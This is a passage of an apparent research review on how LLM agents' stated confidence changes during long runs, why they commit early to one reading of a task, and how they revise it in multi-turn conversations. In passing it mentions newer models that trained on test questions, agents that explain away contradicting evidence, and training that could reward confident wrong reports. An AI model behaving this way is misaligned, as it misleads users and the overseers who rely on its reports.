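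For GPT, though, the new prompt lowered the reviewer's estimates almost equally on good patches (by 0.11) and bad ones (by 0.12), so it doesn't seem to have made the reviewer better at spotting failures. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary reviews gave better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 on good patches and 0.16 on bad ones, and Gemini's by 0.05 and 0.18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest real detection, but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug-finding reviews also cost about twice as much. And a reviewer built on the same model might share the agent's misreading of a request, and would then search for bugs in a report that answers the wrong question.

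The reviewers' overconfidence does not seem to come simply from favoring their own model's work. GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own, and both reviewers were overconfident about both models' patches. This test used only 25 tasks.

### Research agents that change course

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that search the web for hard-to-find answers. They ran five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the much larger Kimi K2.6, on 646 questions, with eight attempts at each question and up to 80 tool calls per attempt. Average stated confidence fell from 77% halfway through an attempt to 65% by the end. Only 31% of attempts succeeded.

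The 46-point gap, which narrows towards the end, doesn't show that the agents were severely overconfident about success, because the main prompt asked for their confidence that "this step will yield high-value, relevant information". An agent could reasonably be 77% sure that its next search will turn up something useful and 31% sure that it will find the answer. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, on one of the models, and the estimates again ranked the runs poorly until near the end. That is a useful check on the ranking, but not on the size of the gap.

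Separating the runs by outcome is more informative. Li and colleagues compared the agent's confidence at the last step with its average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence was 15 points higher at the last step in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points lower in runs that ended with a wrong one. With 31% of runs correct, those changes would average out to almost zero across all runs, but average confidence fell by 12 points between the halfway point and the end. The two comparisons use different baselines and may cover different sets of runs, so they can't be combined into one curve.

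Agents' stated confidence at the last step predicted the outcome well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and at 90% of the run it was still below 0.70. At these earlier points, neither token probabilities nor combinations of several measures predicted the outcome better than stated confidence did.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one search direction for another. They looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, an English test set of web research questions, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true number is probably higher, because this method caught only about three quarters of the switches in a hand-checked sample.

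In one run, the question was about a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, then for schools that fitted both clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during these searches. The last one led it to the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95% as it checked the details. The 70% had little to do with the outcome because it applied to a search that the agent soon abandoned.

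Across the runs, confidence correlated only weakly with the outcome before the agent's last switch of direction (below 0.15) and more strongly five steps after it (0.3 to 0.5). This change appeared for easy, medium and hard questions. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so it's difficult to say how much of the improvement comes from having settled on a direction.

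Coding agents switched less often. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, half of the runs contained a detected switch, with an average of 2.1 per run. Confidence halfway through a run also predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands leave lasting changes, such as edited files, which make it harder to change direction, so the agent's early choices matter more for the outcome.

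This switching shows that agents can give up an approach, but not that they give up a reading of the task. The question about the headmaster meant the same thing throughout, and the agent changed only how it looked for him. An agent with the revenue task could likewise try the sales database, then the accounting system, then old spreadsheets, and assume calendar quarters in all three. A failed search gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere, but a query based on the wrong quarters may run without error and give it no reason to reconsider.

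### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that one can't tell from them alone what makes confidence rise or fall.

| Study | Who gave the estimate | What they could see | What they estimated | Change during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The agent at work | Its own run so far | Chance of resolving the problem | Overconfidence grew in Claude Sonnet models, shrank in GPT-4o |
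| Lin and colleagues | The agent at work | Its own run so far | Chance of final success | Overconfidence grew in all four setups |
| Kaddour and colleagues | A second copy of the model | The task, the code and part of the run | Chance of success | Fell |
| Li and colleagues | The agent at work | Its own run so far | Chance that the next step helps | Rose late in correct runs, fell in incorrect ones |

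Doing the work may make an agent more confident. The agents whose overconfidence grew were judging their own work, while the reviewers whose confidence fell were judging someone else's. If so, the same effect could apply to an agent's reading of the task. An agent that has built thirty tables on calendar quarters would be a poor judge of whether using calendar quarters was a good idea. But Kaddour and colleagues never asked the working agent for its own estimate, so they can't show whether it would have been more confident than the reviewer.

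The wording of the prompts could also explain the difference. Kaddour and colleagues told their mid-run reviewers to consider whether the agent had found the root cause and whether it showed signs of confusion. Even a run that is going well accumulates wrong turns, so this instruction could lower the estimates as the record grows. It would also explain why the estimates rose again at the end, when the reviewer saw a clean patch and none of the wrong turns. The bug-finding prompt shows that wording alone can move estimates of the same patches by more than 10 points.

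Task difficulty seems less likely to be the main reason. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study failed most of their tasks, which could have lowered their reviewers' confidence. But Llama-3.1-8B failed about two thirds of its household tasks and still grew more confident.

Some of the difference may come from the models. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4o moved in opposite directions under identical instructions, so a result for one model may not hold for another. Kaddour and colleagues tested none of the models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

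A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. Researchers could ask the working agent and a fresh copy that reads the record the same question, in the same words, at the same points in the same runs. If only the working agent grows more certain, doing the work is probably the cause. If both become less certain when the prompt mentions confusion, and neither does when the prompt leaves it out, the wording is the more likely cause.

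A second model may also be better than the agent at noticing trouble early. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 watch an agent's BrowseComp runs for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence did better, with 0.93 against 0.81 for the warnings. This was a small trial with one pair of models, but it suggests that a problem can show up in what the agent does before it shows up in its stated confidence.

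### Teaching agents to forecast

Better forecasts are possible with training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each household task several times and learned from how the attempts turned out. Part of its reward at each step depended on the stated confidence c and the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

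If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². Only the last term depends on the stated confidence c, so the agent does best by reporting exactly p. Raising its confidence without evidence would lower its expected reward.

After training, the expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the roughly 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. The agent also got better at distinguishing runs that would succeed from those that would fail, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

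The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at a task were going wrong. Comparing only attempts at the same household task showed no clear improvement, although the same method brought some in TextWorld, a set of text games. For underspecified requests, knowing which tasks tend to fail might be quite valuable. A request for "revenue by quarter" leaves out the same information on every attempt. An agent that had often had such reports rejected might learn to start with low confidence, if the people scoring its work judged it by what the manager meant. If they only checked the arithmetic, training would reward high confidence in a well-calculated report on the wrong quarters.

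*Critic Experience Bank* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. After each run, a language model labels every action as productive or not. When the agent proposes an action in a later run, a second model (the critic) retrieves similar past actions with their labels and uses them to estimate whether the new one will advance the task. These estimates help decide which actions to carry out. However, if the labeling model misreads a request in the same way as the agent, it will label the calendar-quarter queries as productive, and the critic will learn to approve more of them.

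### Probabilities over readings

None of these forecasts measures how likely the agent thinks it is that the manager meant calendar quarters. Measuring that requires keeping track of the other readings too. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of how AI systems represent what users want, finds that they tend to settle on a single interpretation and act on it. The prompt in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* has a model list up to five interpretations of a question and answer each one, but without saying how likely each is. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) samples actions that a customer-service agent might take next under a given interpretation of the user's goal.

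Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, come closer to what is needed. Their system, REVOIR, keeps a short list of hypotheses about what the user wants, each with a weight, and uses the weights to decide whether to ask a question or act. Its beliefs are meant to follow Bayes' rule:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\, P(\text{user's message} \mid \theta, \text{history})$$

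Here θ is a possible intent and b is the probability the system assigns to it. Only the user's messages change the probabilities, so the assistant's own actions don't count as evidence, as Ortega and colleagues recommend. The rule is stricter than it needs to be for an agent that reads files, since it also stops the agent from learning from the company handbook.

REVOIR can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it has a language model propose the hypotheses and score how well each one fits the conversation so far, including the assistant's own messages. The assistant's earlier guesses could therefore influence the scores, even though the rule excludes them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the system on ambiguous questions and household planning, where a simulated user answered its questions, rather than on long runs without a user. But a researcher could use the same kind of scoring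 on a long run, comparing the calendar and fiscal readings every five steps, once with the agent's tables in the history and once without them, and keeping any files the agent had read in both versions. If the calendar reading scored higher only when the tables were included, the agent's own work would be raising its confidence.

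## Do agents settle on one course early in a run?

An agent can settle on one reading of a task without saying how sure it is, by acting on that reading and never trying another. Most research on early settling relies on such behaviour, or on hidden states, rather than on the agent's stated confidence. It also mostly covers how an agent does a task, such as which method or search it tries, rather than how it interprets what the user meant.

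The clearest case comes from agents that train other models. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, analysed 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours to improve a language model by training it further. The agent had to choose a strategy (a training method, a data source and an order of stages) and then work out details such as the learning rate. Agents constantly changed the details from one training attempt to the next, but they changed the strategy in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%).

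The agents chose these strategies before seeing any results, and the choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started with a method that adjusts all of a model's parameters, while Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, usually started with one that adjusts only a small part of them. This difference held for every combination of benchmark and base model.

Agents can have good reason to change strategy rarely, since a good strategy is worth keeping and switching takes time. But on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, no agent changed strategy more than about 11% of the time, even though the trained models' scores stayed close to zero.

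Lim and colleagues then tried to get Claude Opus 4.6 to change strategy. They added a second agent to examine Claude's results and make suggestions. Claude adopted all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. They also copied runs at a midpoint and told Claude to switch to a specific alternative. It did so competently and scored higher than in the original runs on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 points. When they asked Claude to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed the strategy every time.

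The researchers picked the alternatives and tried the switch on one run per benchmark. This shows that a better strategy was available, but not that agents should generally switch more. They used Opus 4.6 because newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, gave more variable results or trained on the test questions. The newest models may not stick to a strategy as firmly.

### Ten runs of the same question

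Another way to look for early settling is to give an agent the same request several times and see when the runs diverge. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models on 19 office tasks, with ten runs each. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is limited evidence that early choices set the course, because even the tasks classed as hard took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which runs could diverge.

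Four of Yagubyan's tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". On these, the agents varied more between runs, both in the tools they used (a similarity of 0.79, against 0.89 for clear tasks) and in the details they gave those tools, such as search terms and dates (0.52 against 0.72). So chance does seem to affect the opening steps more when a request is vague.

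*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), an earlier study by Mehta, reports that an agent's first search query largely determines the rest of its run. But agreement between runs at the second step predicted correct answers at close to chance level (AUROC 0.49 to 0.60).

Mehta and Datta look for settling inside the model, by comparing its hidden states across ten runs of the same question. They did this with Llama-3.1-70B on 100 HotpotQA questions. If all ten runs reach step 4, their hidden states h₁ to h₁₀ form 45 pairs, and the question's score is the average cosine similarity:

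$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

Mehta and Datta call this measure representational commitment.

They compared the score with the variation in run length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. If five runs take 4 steps and five take 8, the result is 2/6, or 0.33. If all ten take 6 steps, it is zero, even if the runs searched for different things. The measure is therefore coarse, but Mehta and Datta found a similar pattern in the sequences of actions.

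Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had steadier runs. The correlation was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. The same pattern appeared in two other models and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps:

| Model | Questions | Step | Correlation with variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.35 |
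| Qwen-2.5-72B | HotpotQA | 4 | −0.65 |
| Phi-3 14B | HotpotQA | 5 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | StrategyQA | 3 | −0.83 |

The lower three figures are less impressive than they look. Each comes from a step and a layer of the network where the correlation was at or near its strongest. Phi-3's correlation was only −0.36 at step 4. The StrategyQA runs also averaged about five steps, so step 3 was already past the middle.

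A more serious problem is that the runs may have had similar hidden states simply because they had read the same articles. The similarity of the text retrieved in the first three steps predicted steady behaviour better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the link with hidden states disappeared. They suggest separating the effects of text and reasoning by replaying the same documents in every run while letting the reasoning vary, but they haven't done this yet.

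The link also appeared only on easy questions, where the correlation was around −0.5, and was close to zero on hard ones. Scores for questions the agent reliably got right overlapped with scores for questions it reliably got wrong, so a high score can't show that an agent settled too soon. Showing that would require a case where the agent passed over evidence that should have changed its course, and these experiments did not record one.

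The score may still help developers find unsteady questions and give them extra runs. With only three partial runs of each question, a monitor could separate the steadiest questions from the least steady with an AUROC of 0.81. Developers would need to check separately whether the answers to the steady questions were right.

### Telling an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle on one strategy. After the third step, they added an instruction to choose one and stay with it, ending with "Do not change strategies or start over; build on what you have learned." They compared this with runs that had no added text and runs that had filler of the same length telling the agent to carry on as normal.

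| Added text | Variability in number of steps | Similarity at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 0.922 |
| Filler | 0.132 | 0.979 |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 0.995 |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the filler and by 15% compared with no added text. The 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reduction was larger against the filler because runs with the filler varied more than runs with no added text, although that difference could be due to chance.

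The filler also made the hidden states more alike without making the agent steadier. Similarity can rise just because every run contains the same new paragraph. This is another reason not to treat similarity as a direct measure of commitment.

The instruction did not improve accuracy. The agent reliably answered 89 questions correctly without the instruction and 88 of those with it. It also still failed the four questions that it had reliably got wrong. With so few wrong answers, the experiment had little chance of showing whether commitment makes mistakes harder to correct. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in practice because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

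### Before a single action

Settling can also happen within one step, while the model is still reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, forced an immediate choice, and recorded the probability of each direction. They counted the action as fixed from the earliest point after which the most probable direction never changed.

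In the median decision, the forced choices stabilised 49% of the way through the reasoning. The top choice had changed six times on average before then, so the model didn't simply keep its first idea. The probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. When the model announced its choice in the text, the forced choices had almost always stabilised earlier, typically by about 500 tokens. An agent that writes "I'll group the sales by calendar quarter" may likewise have settled on that grouping some time before.

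When the model changed its choice, it was seldom because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. Okcu and colleagues asked it questions such as whether there was a wall to its left. Around the point where the action became fixed, the model became slightly more certain about such facts, with its uncertainty falling from 0.39 to 0.34 bits, but its accuracy barely moved, from 82.8% to 83.0%. These figures come from only 45 decisions.

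An action that was fixed in this sense could still be easy to change. When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, the model switched in 62.5% of the cases where it had given its first choice a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice less than 10% of the time overall. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, too, a specific alternative got the agent to change course when a general request to reconsider did not. In both cases, the model seems to lack a step at which it brings up the alternative itself.

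The model made each move as a separate decision. It saw the whole grid each time but had no record of its earlier moves, so it could not stick to an earlier course. The study shows how a single choice forms, but not whether an agent becomes less likely to change its reading of a task after making thirty choices based on it.

### Belief traps

One explanation for why agents get stuck is that they update their beliefs badly and then choose actions that can't put them right. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, developed this account for tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden answer by asking questions. If b(s\*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true answer, they measure its distance from the truth as

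$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^*)$$

This is zero when the agent is certain of the right answer, about 0.7 when it gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 at a probability of 0.1.

Zou and colleagues' central assumption is that, past some threshold, an agent handles each new piece of evidence worse the further its belief is from the truth. Because a single reply can only help so much, beyond a certain distance the expected harm from bad updating is at least as large as the expected benefit of the reply, and the agent stops getting closer to the truth on average. They call this a belief trap. The agent has lost track of what it has already ruled out, so it asks uninformative questions, and the replies can't correct its belief.

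One example is a riddle about a man who commits a murder and then watches someone who looks exactly like him being executed for it. The agent asks whether the executed man was the murderer's identical twin, learns that he was, and then asks the same question in different words. A useful next question would have been whether the murderer had framed his twin.

The mathematical result depends on the assumption that updating gets worse with distance. Zou and colleagues tested this assumption on only one task, with two Qwen2.5 models, and found that it held.

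A belief trap also differs from growing certainty. If the correct reading is fiscal quarters and an agent gives it a probability of 0.1, the agent is equally far from the truth whether it puts the other 0.9 on calendar quarters or spreads it over nine other readings, but it is confident only in the first case.

Traps also interfere with training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a task many times and learns from which attempts succeed. If it asks an excellent first question, then twenty useless ones, and fails, training based only on the final result may discourage the excellent question along with the rest. Zou and colleagues' method, T3, cuts an attempt short once it stops making progress. In a number-guessing game, it stops the attempt when the agent guesses a number that earlier replies have ruled out. In a puzzle about identifying hidden circuits, it stops after three turns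 that eliminate no candidates.

This helped a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a good deal on some tasks. With one training algorithm, its success rate at guessing numbers rose from 61% to 91%. With another, its success rate at identifying circuits rose from 62% to 78%. On the riddles, it gained between zero and about eight points, depending on the algorithm.

Some of the benefit came just from making attempts shorter. Ending attempts at random, with a 10% chance at each step, raised the circuit score from 62% to 69%. The traps on these puzzles may also mainly affect weaker models, since OpenAI's o3-mini solved over 90% of both the number and circuit tasks without any of this training. It did much worse at estimating a user's film preferences, where it couldn't list the possible answers and rule them out, and working out what a user meant may be more like the film task.

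T3 only changes training, so it wouldn't interrupt a deployed agent that was already on the wrong course. It also relies on clear signs of whether the agent is making progress, such as repeated guesses, which the revenue report lacks. Thirty successful queries by calendar quarter would look like steady progress even if calendar quarters were the wrong choice.

In a follow-up, *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that training can make agents more likely to keep their initial judgment. They trained a model to diagnose patients by asking questions, and based the reward only on the final diagnosis. The model's score rose from 41 to 61, but a measure of how consistently it kept its initial judgment also rose, from 79 to 93. When the researchers replaced all the patients' answers with "Unknown",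 the untrained model lost about 11 points and the trained one only 5.5. The trained model got more of its score from the opening description and less from what it learned by asking.

A model that still scores 55.5 without any answers probably starts from better initial judgments than before, so it is partly reasonable for it to keep them more often. But it may have learned to do without the answers when it could have learned to use them. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for finished reports might learn to guess what managers usually mean, but learn little about checking what a particular manager means.

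### When the story holds together

*Let It Go*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a failure closer to a misread request. It defines "narrative lock-in" as an agent's tendency to mistake a fluent, self-consistent explanation for the truth of the task. The explanation then shapes how the agent plans and interprets later evidence. Suppose the revenue agent has already decided on calendar quarters when it notices that its totals don't match last year's presentation. It might attribute the difference to late refunds instead of reconsidering that choice.

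According to *Let It Go*, asking the agent to reflect or adding a critic often fails to break the lock-in, because the critic may start from the same false premise. The proposed remedy, Nexus, keeps supervision separate from the work. One component logs what the agent did, another records the state of the task independently of the agent's account, and a third compares the agent's claims with this evidence and steps in when they don't match. For the revenue report, Nexus might point out that nothing in the log supports the claim that the manager wanted calendar quarters.

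The abstract describes the results as preliminary and gives no figures for its claim that Nexus "can reduce error-path persistence". The experiments covered eight kinds of task and four models, but they were designed to trigger lock-in, so they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Settled but not necessarily sure

Agents can also repeat the same mistake across runs. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 software bugs. On some bugs, an agent submitted a plausible fix in all five runs and every fix failed. These cases made up 68% of GPT-5's failing runs and 80% of Llama 4's. Mehta attributes them to the agent misinterpreting the task the same way each time, though some of the bugs may simply have been too hard.

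"Confident" here means that the agent submitted its work, not that it reported a high probability of being right. If an agent chose between two readings at random, it would pick the wrong one in all five runs only about 3% of the time, so repeated misreadings point to a consistent preference. But the preference could be slight, because an agent that always acts on the reading it finds more likely will choose calendar quarters in every run, whether it gives that reading a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

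How steadily an agent behaves therefore doesn't show whether it has grown more or less sure of its reading. The research agents that Li and colleagues studied often switched search directions, which an agent can do without questioning what the user meant.

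## Do models revise an early reading when the missing details arrive?

An early guess does little harm if the agent drops it once the missing detail arrives. Suppose the finance manager looks at a first table of revenue by calendar quarter and writes, "Our fiscal year starts on 1 February." The agent should then regroup the sales by fiscal quarter. Researchers test this by giving a model a request in pieces and scoring the final work. The scores measure behaviour, so they can't show how sure the model was of its first reading. Most of these tests are conversations with little or no tool use, and the next detail comes only a reply or two after the early reading.

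In the best-known experiment, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*) split 600 complete instructions into pieces called shards. One instruction was a school maths problem about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and the others supply the facts one message at a time. A model that doesn't yet know about the melting would calculate three hours, but the correct answer is five.

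Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fit the conversation, so a model that asked how fast Jay works could get an answer. The conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or no shards were left.

Two control conditions gave the model the whole task at once, either as the original instruction or as a bulleted list of all the shards. Models scored about 95% as well on the list as on the original, so splitting and rewording the instruction lost little information.

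The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on each instruction, ten times with the whole instruction given at once and ten times with the details given one at a time. Scores were on average 39% lower when the details came one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, fell from 98 to 36 on tool calls and from 90 to 64 on maths. Scores fell even though a model could make several attempts over the turns and got credit for its best one (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the published version).

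The number of pieces mattered little. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped even when the instruction came in only two parts. But the same models showed no drop when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences add to a translation without changing what is already there, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Performance seems to drop when a new detail means redoing earlier work.

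### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into lower aptitude and higher unreliability by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. Aptitude is a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability is the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Suppose a model averages 60 over ten instructions. If it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each one in six of its ten runs, both are 100.

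On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but success in a given run depended much more on luck. The way aptitude is measured makes this pattern more likely, because on a task scored right or wrong, a model keeps an aptitude of 100 as long as a few of its ten runs succeed.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, didn't solve the unreliability. With the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 3 and 7 when they got the whole instruction at once. Laban and colleagues suggest that a single different word in an early reply can change how the rest of the conversation goes.

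### A guess that outlived the details

One of the failed conversations shows how this can happen. The user wanted a total calorie count, and the correct answer was 85,000. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the weakest in the experiment, and its first reply described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. The user then supplied the real details, and the model understood them correctly, but in the fourth turn it was also updating figures it had made up. The calculation became needlessly complicated, and the model finally gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was only half of the calculation.

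The model took in the new facts but didn't remove the details it had made up earlier. The user's messages only added information and didn't tell it to remove anything. An agent working for the finance manager could fail the same way if it added a note about the fiscal year to its report but left the calendar-quarter tables in place.

Such leftovers seem to have been common. On four of the tasks, the last answer in a conversation was typically 20% to 300% longer than an answer to the whole instruction. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models added to their old answers when they should have rewritten them.

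Models also scored higher when they waited longer before giving a full answer. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. Some of this difference may be an artefact of how the turns were counted. A conversation stops as soon as the model is right, so a correct first answer is always in the last turn. If Laban and colleagues counted only the turns that took place, they would have placed such an answer in the last fifth however early it came.

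Some failures have little to do with the first guess, because a model can also miss a detail by neglecting the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, each turn brought new documents. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to the newest documents, compared with 8% for documents from the second or third turn.

### Repeating what the user said

If the models had simply lost track of the details, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on four of the tasks. In one, the user repeated all the earlier details in every message. In the other, the user restated everything once, in an extra message at the end.

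| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the details in every message recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. The final recap recovered about half of each model's loss, but it also gave the model one more attempt. It isn't a realistic remedy, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last.

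The recap gives the model the same complete set of details as the list, but GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the list. The main difference was that the recap came after a conversation that included the model's own wrong answers. One possible cause is contextual inertia, a model's tendency to keep following its earlier responses. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask for a summary of everything they have requested and take it to a new conversation.

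### A user who never objects

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause. They argue that an early guess can be a sensible response to a vague request, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies, and users typically prefer a provisional answer to several questions. They think the problem arises because the simulated user never corrects a wrong guess, so the model treats the next message as a sign that the guess was fine.

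The instructions for the simulated user support this. They describe someone "inherently lazy" who gives minimal information, and they don't mention objecting to a wrong assumption. A real manager who saw calendar-quarter tables would probably complain, so a model could reasonably grow surer of its guess when an ordinary user stays silent, but the same reasoning would mislead it with this simulated user.

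Liu and colleagues express their view as an equation:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{conversation}) = \sum_{\text{intent}} P(\text{response} \mid \text{intent})\,P(\text{intent} \mid \text{conversation})$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it has understood. The second, which they blame, is how well it works out what the request is. The equation assumes that once the model has worked out what the user wants, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its response.

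One proposed remedy adds a second model, the mediator, which reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The original model then answers that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the original full instructions.

| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per turn | With rewriting | Share of loss recovered |
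|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the whole instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Plain memory aids helped much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with Mem0, a tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, so forgetting the facts doesn't seem to be the main problem.

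### Which explanation fits better?

Rewriting states the request clearly and removes the model's earlier guesses from view. One of the mediator's rules is to collect the details the user gave while "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". If models rely too heavily on their own earlier answers, as Laban and colleagues believe, removing those answers should help even if the request were no clearer.

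Two tests that Liu and colleagues don't report would separate the explanations. One would show the model the rewritten request with the old conversation still in its context, and the other would have the simulated user object to wrong guesses. The recap test is close to the first, and GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower on it than on the list. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the rest of the conversation stops mattering once the request is clear.

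Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap. When the user leaves something out, they say, a model can only fall back on what an average user would want, and a larger model only guesses that more accurately. This is true of the first turn, but by the last turn the user has supplied everything, and the mediator writes a good request from the same conversation that the original model misread.

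Training has closed most of the gap in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) worked with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, whose maths scores fell by at least 31% when the details came gradually. They first trained each model to wait or ask a question while details were missing. Then they adjusted it until its predictions at the end of a conversation matched those it made from the full list of details. The trained models recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, even though the simulated user still never objected. Part of the gain may come from guessing less, which leaves less to revise.

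On balance, the results favour Laban and colleagues' explanation of why models fail at the end of a conversation. The models have all the details by then but handle them badly because of the earlier turns. Liu and colleagues are probably right that guessing at the start is often reasonable, and a user who objected to the guess might prevent much of the damage.

### Newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 experiment are now well out of date, so its scores mainly describe an older generation. According to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop was 33%, down from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. *TurnWise* (2026), a separate test of chat models, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn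 answers.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine newer models and varied what changed during the conversation. The user might reveal a missing detail, change a detail already given, or move on to a related task. Each kind of change happened twice. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5.5 got right:

| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software fixes |
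|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two details revealed late | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two details changed | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Late details lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 3 to 6 points on three of the four tasks. The drop on search was larger, but its size is uncertain with 100 questions, and the search score was higher when the conversation included all six changes. GPT-5.5 also did well when the user explicitly changed a detail, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' view that clear corrections help.

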